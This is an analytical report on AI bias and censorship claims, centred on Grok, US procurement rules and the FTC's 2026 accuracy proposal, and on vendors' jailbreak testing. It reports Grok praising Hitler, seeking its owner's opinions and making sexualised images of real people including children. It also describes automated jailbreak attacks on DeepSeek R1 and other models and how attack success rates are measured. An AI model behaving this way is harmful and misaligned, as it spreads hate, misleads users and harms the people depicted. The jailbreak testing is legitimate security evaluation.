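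*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, behind only OpenAI's. On average, the raters saw no significant slant in Google's or DeepSeek's models. When the researchers repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of all. Hall, who reports the result in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, calls it "quite surprising" given Musk's views.

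These results are awkward for xAI, but they don't show that Grok was untruthful. The researchers chose questions that depend mostly on values, where no answer is simply correct, and measured how raters perceived the answers. Hall acknowledges that what people see as neutral may not be accurate. He also discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, a competitor of xAI, on unrelated matters. But the raters didn't know which company's model had written each answer, so loyalty to a company can't have swayed them.

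The study also found that a short instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced the slant people saw. xAI writes Grok's standing instructions, so it could probably have removed much of that slant easily.

More recent measurements of Grok's political slant disagree. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that placed Grok in the left-leaning majority, another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight, and a third that found it the most ideologically expressive of nine. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared Grok 4.3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and found that slant depended on the subject. Both models leaned clearly towards Ukraine in its war with Russia. Grok went along more readily than GPT-5.4 mini with pro-Israel framings and with requests to write in favour of the American and Israeli side against Iran, but less readily with arguments for more immigration.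 The study also found that templated prompts produced results further from neutral than AI-written prompts did, which may be one reason tests of slant disagree.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, offers a more direct comparison because xAI presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

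Koch and Posztos found that the politicians' own ideology explains this pattern better than party bias does. Grokipedia's biographies of the most conservative politicians were further right than Wikipedia's, and its biographies of the most liberal were further left. Republicans got no extra help in races where Musk's political fund, America PAC, had spent money. The study can't show which encyclopedia is closer to the truth, because it measures Grokipedia against Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own.

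A customer who bought Grok to avoid left-leaning answers would probably have been disappointed in 2025. In 2026 the same customer might like its answers on Israel or immigration, but that would reflect a different slant and wouldn't show that Grok is objective.

### Faulty instructions

Grok's behaviour depends heavily on its system prompt, and in 2025 xAI repeatedly had to explain what was in it. United Nations University's *Grok 3’s Brush with Censorship* describes the first controversy, which began within days of Grok 3's launch, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without approval and the company had removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change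 and started publishing its system prompts.

The worst episode came on 8 July 2025, when Grok's account on X praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update rather than the underlying model. It said the update had put outdated code into use for 16 hours, and that this code had added instructions to the account's prompt.

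xAI said its staff had experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, and it named three. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The third told it to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Together, the company said, these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hateful posts in the same thread. xAI removed the outdated code and published the new prompt.

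This account is plausible and unusually specific. It also damages the pitch, because the third instruction is close to what Musk had been telling customers since 2023. It is unclear how much harm the third instruction did by itself. An instruction to match the tone of other people's posts would be risky for any chatbot on a social network with extremists.

xAI corrected another fault a few days later. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should align its answers with the company's, and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. This fault got less attention than the Hitler posts, but it is more relevant to a claim of truth-seeking. Looking up the owner's opinion is a poor way to find out what is true.

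### The sexualised images

Grok's next scandal was over sexualised images and had little to do with truth. At the end of 2025, users on X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories* that Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

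Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. Journalists who asked xAI for comment got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". In January 2026 X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

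Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations the same month. By April SpaceX was warning investors that it might lose access to some markets because of such investigations, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes another warning, about features such as a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. According to askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses of all kinds, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's images.

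The dispute over who is responsible has since moved to the courts. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X itself, according to Masnick and Bode. By July 2026 xAI was suing a user over such images, and other people were suing xAI. In December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. New Mexico alleges that Grok produced sexualised pictures of real children living there, and that employees' warnings had no effect. No court has ruled on these allegations.

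The affair exposes a weakness in marketing fewer refusals as more truth. Fewer refusals can make a model more truthful, as when it discusses a subject that others avoid. But a fake photograph of a real woman undressed is a falsehood, and a model could refuse to make one and still answer every factual question.

### Sales to the government and the public

On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's posts about Hitler, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI announced a range of products called Grok for Government the same day. Musk had criticised the other three companies' models, but their contracts had the same maximum value as xAI's, so the award is not evidence that the department considered Grok more truthful.

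The July posts had some effect on civilian sales. WIRED reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, dropped xAI from a planned deal because of the posts, and that the White House later told the GSA to add Grok. In September 2025 the GSA announced that each agency could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. At that price, the deal is poor evidence of what agencies thought of the product.

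The pitch came closest to an official endorsement in January 2026, during the image scandal, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX's base in Texas that Grok would run on the department's networks and promised that its AI would not be "woke". By June the government was defending xAI in court. Bode and Masnick's *Xai stories* describes a pollution lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres, in which the Justice Department argued that shutting off this power would threaten AI development that "supports the Department of War's military operations".

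Critics held Grok to Musk's own standard of truthfulness. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in September 2025 to ask how xAI had won its contract, citing Grok's misinformation and antisemitic posts. The consumer group Public Citizen and more than 30 other organisations had already asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They argued that Grok did not meet the government's "Preventing Woke AI" order, which requires agencies to buy models that are truthful and politically neutral. A coalition of such groups repeated the demand after the image scandal.

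Public use of Grok also grew during the worst of the publicity. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, up 31% from 89 million in December. Some people may have come for the image editing, so the increase doesn't show that they believed the pitch about truthfulness. Business customers have been harder to win, and SpaceX told investors that it had a limited number of customers for its AI products compared with some competitors.

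xAI's advertising has since changed. When Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, Zac Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, wrote that the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. A month later SpaceX promoted Grok 4.7 partly on its safeguards, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports. The company claimed record results on two tests of how well a model blocks malicious biology and hacking requests. Three years earlier it had sold Grok on the questions it would answer. Biologists and security specialists would also want to know how often Grok 4.7 blocks legitimate work.

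### A bad idea or bad execution?

A defender of xAI could say that each incident had its own cause, such as an unapproved edit or old code, and that none of them refutes Musk's view of the industry. This defense is partly right. DeepSeek's censorship and the refused protest flyers show that political caution can make a model less truthful or less useful, and Grok's posts in July 2025 don't disprove that.

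But "most objective" is a claim about the chatbot xAI sells, and customers get that chatbot with whatever instructions are in force that day. By the company's own account, bad instructions reached the public in February, May and July of 2025. Even if Musk's theory is sound and the failures came from poor execution, a product that fails this often does not support the advertised claim, because it is not reliably truthful.

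The July posts also count somewhat against the theory. Some offensive statements are true but many are false, so telling a model not to worry about giving offence removes a reason to hold back a claim without adding a reason to check it. xAI seems to have understood this, since days before the posts it had added a line to Grok's published prompt allowing politically incorrect claims as long as they were "well substantiated". The rule is sensible, but it only works if Grok can tell which claims are well substantiated, and xAI needs to show that it can.

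xAI could test its claim that Grok is more truthful than its rivals with a few hundred factual questions on politically charged subjects, half with answers that embarrass the left and half with answers that embarrass the right. Each model should be tested in the version, and with the instructions, that customers get. If Grok made the fewest errors on both halves, xAI would have real evidence for its claim.

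## The US government adopts the censorship argument: purchasing rules and the FTC's 2026 proposal

In 2025 and 2026, American officials adopted the argument that developers train their models to put politics ahead of the truth. They applied it first to the models that federal agencies buy, then proposed applying it to models sold to the public. The second step is much harder to defend, because the government can mostly choose what it buys, but the First Amendment limits how it can regulate other people's speech.

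### Missouri's letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. He treated this as possible consumer deception under state law and demanded internal records on how the companies shaped such answers. The Verge pointed out that Microsoft's chatbot had declined to give a ranking.

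Bailey reasoned that the companies present their chatbots as neutral finders of fact, so a slanted answer breaks a promise to the customer. His example was poor because ranking presidents calls for a judgment, and deception law generally doesn't cover honest opinions. A single answer is also weak evidence of what a company trained its model to do, since chatbots answer the same question differently from one day to the next. But the FTC used much the same reasoning a year later, with better examples.

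### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In its AI plan, published the same day, the White House demanded systems "free from top-down ideological bias" (quoted in The Conversation's *AI free from bias and ideology is a fantasy*).

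The order's best evidence was that in February 2024, Google's Gemini drew America's founders and other historical figures as the wrong race. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google had therefore admitted that well-meant training made its product less accurate and less useful. It also paused the feature within days, which suggests that ordinary embarrassment can lead companies to correct such errors quickly.

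The neutrality principle covers only what developers do on purpose. City Journal, a conservative think tank's magazine, has argued that chatbots lean left but acknowledges that the lean "isn't necessarily deliberate". Models absorb it from their training text, and the people who rate answers during later training can strengthen it unintentionally. An agency that found a model slanted would still have to work out whether anyone had intended the slant.

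The order is less neutral than its principles, because it names critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable ideas, but no ideas from the right. The FTC's proposal went against the order's statement that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace.

### What a vendor must document

The White House budget office turned the order into contract terms in memo M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. For a language model, an agency must obtain at least four things from the vendor:

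- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the product
- a model card, system card or similar report
- guidance for the people who will use it
- a way for those users to report answers that break the two principles

An agency that wants more information can ask how the vendor's training and system prompts affect the accuracy of answers, how the vendor tested for bias, what controls the agency will have, and what any reseller has changed. The memo discourages agencies from demanding secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its product. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

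The memo requires paperwork but sets no performance standard, such as a political test or a maximum error rate. Large developers already publish most of the four items, so they can easily meet the minimum, and meeting it does little to help an agency judge which model is more truthful. The reporting channel could be more useful because it would collect failures from daily work rather than from the vendor's own tests.

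The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing the judgments they have built in, for example by showing the agency the system prompt. This option is sensible, since a buyer could have spotted Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Trump by reading its system prompt. Slant that comes from training is much harder to spot this way because it may not be written down anywhere.

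### From purchasing to regulation

On the day of the budget office's memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace varied state AI laws with a single national policy. The order directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deception applies when state laws require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". It also named Colorado's AI law as one that might force models to give false results.

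TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, asked the FTC in March to take public comments before acting. The agency agreed to take comments, although it doesn't have to for a policy statement. The FTC (2026) announced its proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and said their answers would help advance Trump's AI goals.

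At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) assumed that a final version would follow by the autumn. The Register would publish that version as a separate document, so the entry doesn't show whether the FTC later adopted one, and the proposal's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. A final statement would not bind anyone by itself, and the FTC would still have to prove its theory in court against a particular company. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding guidance an agency gives.

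### The FTC's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers that serve their own goals.
3. A company that secretly steers its model, directing outputs toward objectives that users did not set or expect, gives them something else.
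4. The difference matters to customers, who may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised or rely on answers that are worse by design.

The FTC concludes that undisclosed steering is likely to deceive, whether the company wanted profit, had given in to its employees' politics or was obeying a state law.

The FTC supports its first premise with the companies' own advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of it, including xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's promise that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure". These slogans differ in how much they promise. "Accurate" is a factual claim, but *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) describes "Meet your thinking partner", another phrase the FTC quotes, as close to puffery. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning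 office from 2018 to 2021, objects that the agency has derived one promise for a whole industry from several companies' different advertisements.

The second premise rests mainly on a figure from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research: more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. As Sayyed points out, this shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they think the developer was aiming for. Someone could trust a chatbot while assuming that it is also designed to be polite, lawful and safe. The FTC accepts that models pursue several goals at once and that users often expect this. Researchers could survey people at little cost to find out which goals they expect.

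The evidence that companies do what the third premise describes is even weaker. The FTC suggests that a developer might train a model to correct "historical injustices" in its factual answers, build in "equity" goals or avoid politically sensitive subjects without telling users. According to BCLP, all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. Sayyed traces the claim about historical injustices to a single Fox News report that characterised an Anthropic employee's remarks. R1's answers about China and Grok's instruction about Musk would have been better examples, because both are documented cases of a model steered in a way that users had no reason to expect.

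### What it exempts and what disclosure would cure

Under the proposal, a wrong answer that comes from the limits of the technology is not deceptive, though a company that understates how often its model makes mistakes could still be liable. The proposal also allows inaccurate output that users ask for, such as fiction. The FTC does not object to models that refuse to produce illegal content or to help with cyberattacks.

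These exemptions cover only part of safety training, because much of what models decline to write is lawful, including explicit fiction, a good deal of medical advice and textbook virology. PPC Land notes that the FTC doesn't define the line between routine safety training and ideological steering. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a safe harbor (protection from liability) for good-faith safety measures. Sayyed similarly suggested that the FTC confirm that refusals consistent with a company's disclosed policies are lawful.

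In all other cases, a company may steer its model as it likes if it tells users clearly and prominently. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

The FTC's proposal follows ordinary advertising law but is difficult to apply to a chatbot. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) asks whether a company could simply announce that its answers comply with anti-discrimination law, and how often it would have to repeat the announcement. Users would soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every answer. A notice that appeared only on affected answers would be far more useful, such as one telling a user that the service limits what it will say about elections.

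The Oversight Board's example of models that would write a flyer about Trump but not about Xi Jinping would be a good test of the FTC's theory. If a developer had chosen that policy and hidden it, the theory would fit well, and an honest notice would fix the problem. If the pattern was an accident of training, it would probably count as an ordinary fault.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's original AI law required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC argues that the new law raises many of the same concerns, because a developer could be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its model and might alter accurate outputs to avoid being sued.

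Whether the FTC is right can depend on how accurate a model is before its developer adjusts it. Suppose a bank wants a model to approve applicants with a default risk below 10%, and the model would approve 60% of one racial group and 45% of another. If the risk estimates are correct, raising the second group's approval rate to 60% means approving people above the bank's limit. A bank that wasn't told would have a fair complaint. But if poor data make the model overstate the second group's risk, correcting the error would approve more of its members and make the estimates more accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 counterparts including Colorado's, argued that correcting bias can improve accuracy.

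The FTC moves from this concern to preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. It concedes that the FTC Act doesn't expressly override state laws, but reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with a federal ban on deception, so the federal ban overrides it.

The weak point is the word "requiring". Colorado's law may push a developer to change its model, but the developer can obey the law and tell customers about the change, which removes the deception under the FTC's own theory. Sayyed makes this argument, and it is hard to answer. In the bank example, disclosure would take one paragraph in a contract between two businesses.

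Arnold & Porter suggests the reply that a state law can also be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. The FTC could argue that Colorado pushes developers into changes too complicated to disclose fully. The FTC would need evidence about real products to support this, and Sayyed doubts that the burden of disclosure could ever be enough. No court had ruled on the theory when the FTC published it.

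### The objections

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for digital rights, argue that there is no neutral model for a developer to distort. Everything that makes a model a usable product, from answering questions to stopping at the right point, comes from later training in which people pick the answers they prefer. They write that accuracy is a clear concept for a system that reads medical scans, less clear for one that ranks job applicants, and incoherent as a description of a whole chatbot.

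They are right about a chatbot as a whole, but some individual answers, such as an account of who signed the Declaration of Independence, can be true or false however the developer trained it. But the FTC's examples of what people use chatbots for include relationships and spirituality, where there is usually no correct answer to depart from. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources that the company said it would. This would still cover some serious cases, including a secret instruction to ignore certain sources.

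The same three groups also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. They compare it to a federal agency telling newspapers that promising readers the truth obliges them to change their editorial policies or print a prominent confession of bias. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court said it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The comparison is powerful, but *Moody* didn't decide whether a developer's training choices count as protected speech, and Justice Barrett noted in that case that AI raises an open question.

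The agency's examples make the constitutional problem worse. They concern equity, disparate impact and left-wing ideology, while the exemptions cover refusals the agency approves of. Sayyed notes that a user who receives an undisclosed safety refusal has been steered in the same formal sense as one whose answer was shaped by an equity goal. To enforce a rule against hidden steering, the agency has to treat both alike or provide evidence that people expect one and not the other. The three groups warn that otherwise a later administration could use the same rule against models it considered wrong about vaccines or the climate.

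Conservative and libertarian critics share much of this concern. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC about state laws and cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. But it also warns of a "Pandora's Box" and of "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. It wants the agency to deal narrowly with state laws that obstruct interstate commerce. The libertarian Cato Institute also agrees that state laws raise free speech problems and urges the FTC to be restrained about its own powers.

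Keith Fentonmiller wrote in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), on the technology policy site Techdirt, that the FTC has not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". He compared the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. The comparison is imperfect because the 1978 plan would have restricted advertisements, while this one offers companies a way to comply by disclosing more. But his complaint about evidence is fair, since the FTC's own claims about what AI companies do and what their customers expect would not meet the reasonable-basis standard that it sets for advertisers.

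### The best defence

A defender of the proposal can point out that deception law does not require the FTC to find anyone who was actually misled. The lack of a victim is also less damaging to a policy statement, which looks ahead, than it would be in a lawsuit. The harm is hard to observe because customers can tell when a chatbot refuses a request but usually can't tell when it leaves something out of an answer. *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that companies should have to disclose the values they build into models because the public knows little about those choices.

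FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a supportive comment from a national security think tank, adds evidence that people depend on AI answers. It cites a Pew study of Google searches in which people clicked on a source cited in an AI summary only 1% of the time. FDD wants the FTC to go further and make companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. The proposal lacks the partisan slant of the FTC's examples, but it addresses a different problem. A model may rely heavily on state media simply because they are free and plentiful, even if the developer never chose to favour them.

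Defenders of the proposal on free speech grounds say the FTC would punish companies for describing a product falsely, not for the opinions the product expresses, so a company could still sell an openly progressive or conservative chatbot. Arnold & Porter expects the agency to argue that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. Even Sayyed supports much of the proposal, including the principles that deception law applies to AI, that motive is irrelevant, and that a buried disclaimer does not correct a deceptive claim.

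This defence works for a narrow version of the rule. If a company advertises a truth-seeking chatbot but secretly instructs it to disregard criticism of the owner, the company has misled customers about something they can reasonably care about, and the FTC could prove it from the advertisement and the system prompt. The FTC would not need a theory of what all AI companies have promised, a definition of ideology or a view on Colorado. The narrow rule would also apply equally to companies of any politics. Even Grok's instruction about Musk might not have justified a lawsuit, since xAI said it was unapproved and removed it.

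Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also offer a better remedy than a general admission of bias, which is a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts. They suggest it might survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists and the company would not have to describe its own beliefs. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Under the July 2025 order, the government already accepts such disclosure from its vendors, so the administration could have proposed the same disclosure to the public.

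### How much did the vendors have to do with it?

In 2023 Musk began accusing rivals of training their AI to lie, and two years later the government made a similar accusation. The timing doesn't show that he influenced officials, who had other sources for the idea, such as Gemini's pictures of the founders, which were in the news for weeks. There is direct evidence that someone who was not selling a model helped shape the July 2025 order. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, publicly credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo with helping to define "woke" for the order, and Rufo said he had also helped to identify such ideas in the rules that companies write for their models.

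There is better evidence that vendors influenced the effort to override state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House, in public submissions on its AI plan, for federal rules that would override state ones. Executive Order 14365 pursued that goal. But asking to be free of 50 sets of rules is different from claiming that safety training distorts the truth, and neither company had an interest in having the FTC examine its models for hidden ideology.

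xAI's interests were closer to the government's. It sued Colorado over the original law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side 15 days later. PPC Land reports that the court then barred Colorado from enforcing the law, or any amended version, until the state had finished writing its rules and the judge had ruled on the challenge. The lawsuit shows that the company and the administration had the same target. It can't have prompted Executive Order 14365, which had named Colorado's law four months earlier.

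Lobbying records alone can't show whether a company supported the order. Federal law requires companies to report which issues they lobbied on, which agencies they contacted and how much they spent, but not what they asked for. A company that reported lobbying the White House on AI in the summer of 2025 could have supported the order, opposed it or been lobbying about something else.

The comments on the FTC's proposal don't suggest that the industry had asked for it. NetChoice said the draft "falls short in key areas" and asked the FTC to treat companies that build models separately from those that use them, set objective standards, and protect companies that comply with state law. It also told the FTC that guidance cannot replace a law passed by Congress. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents more than 1,200 companies, also filed a comment. Trade associations speak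 for members with different interests, so these comments don't show what each developer wanted, and a company that liked the proposal could have said so in private.

The vendors' clearest contribution, probably unintended, was their slogans, which the FTC used as its evidence that the whole industry had promised accuracy. The FTC quoted Anthropic and OpenAI as well as xAI, so companies that had never called their rivals censored helped supply the legal basis for the charge.

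## Security companies: selling protection by showing that built-in safety fails

Security companies agree with the sellers of uncensored models that safety training has serious faults, but they want customers to add protection rather than remove it. They use the brittleness argument, which holds that because a determined user can get round a model's training, a business should also buy a separate filter, or guardrail. To sell guardrails, a company usually tests a famous new model, publishes a high attack success rate and recommends the kind of product it sells. These tests have found real weaknesses, but showing that a guardrail would fix them requires separate evidence.

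### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

On 15 January 2025 the networking company Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense, a product meant to protect businesses from data leaks and misuse of AI tools. *Cisco Unveils AI Defense* (McCann, 2025) reported that it would be available in March. On 31 January, while DeepSeek's R1 model was making headlines worldwide, Cisco published a security test of it. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 "failed every single test".

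Cisco ran the test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and ran an automated attack program on each one. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The program succeeded on all 50 prompts, and the whole assessment cost less than $50.

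The post then stressed the importance of "third-party guardrails that provide consistent, reliable safety and security protections". It said the testing method was similar to the one in AI Defense, so the test also demonstrated the product.

Succeeding 50 times out of 50 implies, with 95% confidence, that the program's true success rate against R1 on such prompts is about 93% or more. If the rate were 93%, the program would get that result less than 3% of the time (0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.027). Because Cisco chose the prompts at random, this conclusion applies to all of HarmBench. Venice's 2.2% refusal rate doesn't support a similar generalization.

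The result applies only to the set of prompts tested. It doesn't measure ordinary use, since every prompt was harmful and came with an attack. It also doesn't give the rate for a finished product, such as a bank's chatbot that runs R1 behind the bank's own filters.

The comparison with other models is less reliable. ITPro lists five, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, had an attack success rate of 26%, according to SecurityWeek. With 13 prompts out of 50, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 40%, so o1-preview was clearly more resistant than R1. But TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is 48 out of 50, and chance could easily explain the two-prompt difference from R1.

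The Llama result also counts against Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. Llama 3.1, a conventional model without R1's reasoning training, did almost as badly. One reader commented under the post that DeepSeek had probably put little effort into safety, and the test can't rule that out.

Cisco's advice to buy a guardrail had the least support. Its test is good evidence that R1 is easy to jailbreak, but Cisco gave no figure for how many of the 50 attacks would still succeed with AI Defense in front of R1. The test therefore provides no evidence that third-party guardrails are "consistent" or "reliable".

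Some readers took the result as a recommendation for R1. One wrote that not blocking prompts "seems like a feature to me", and another concluded that R1 was better because it was less censored. Cisco published the figure as a warning, but Venice could have used it in advertising, because a high attack success rate and a low refusal rate can describe the same behaviour.

### What a fair comparison reports

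To compare attack success rates, a buyer needs to know where the prompts came from, how many attempts the attacker had, who judged the answers, how each model was set up and which other models took the same test. The buyer also needs the false alarm rate on harmless inputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published comparisons can go badly wrong when these details differ.

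Some prompts used to test jailbreaks aren't harmful. One large study of jailbreaks included "harmful" prompts that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did. A model that sensibly answered the other nine would have looked unsafe.

A company that quotes a "HarmBench score" could be using either of two tests based on the same well-known prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that one popular leaderboard gives models the HarmBench requests directly, while the original benchmark combines them with 16 attack methods.

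The number of attempts matters even more, because an attack success rate usually counts the harmful requests that were eventually answered, not the individual attempts that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for a method that had 392 attempts at each request, and 31% for a method that had one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Cisco didn't disclose how many attempts its program made on each prompt, so R1 may have answered on the first attempt or only after many.

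Errors by the judge, which is often another AI model, can create a difference between two equally safe systems:

measured rate = a × (true rate) + b × (1 − true rate)

Here a is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes, and b is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Suppose half of the attacks on each system succeed. If a is 90% and b is 30% for the first system, the measured success rate is 60%. If a is 76% and b is 16% for the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so a seller could truthfully advertise the judge's overall accuracy and still publish a misleading comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

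Settings include the system prompt, any filters, whether reasoning is on and the exact version of the model. Cisco set the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to 0 so that others could reproduce the results. But it didn't say which size of R1 it tested or whose service it used. These details can change the results, as Perplexity discovered when its compressed model censored topics that the full-precision one discussed.

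Some testers are more open about these limits. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its results are uncertain because of the choice of prompts and errors by the judging model, that it doesn't test sustained conversations, and that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

False alarms are what security companies most often have a commercial reason to leave out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, accounts for them in a new index for models. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids the dating-app problem.

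The index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable ones without filters. This realistically reflects what attackers face, but the results can't separate the effects of safety training from those of a developer's filters. Cisco, which sells guardrails, and Nous Research, which advertises fewer refusals, both supported the list of risks published alongside the index, so they agree on at least some of what to measure.

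### Fifteen models in 2026

Cisco published a much larger study, *Proprietary Problems*, in May 2026. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt during the conversation. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
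|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) conveyed the message Cisco wanted. Cisco argued in its announcement that if no model can withstand persistent attackers, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and said its findings would inform products including AI Defense.

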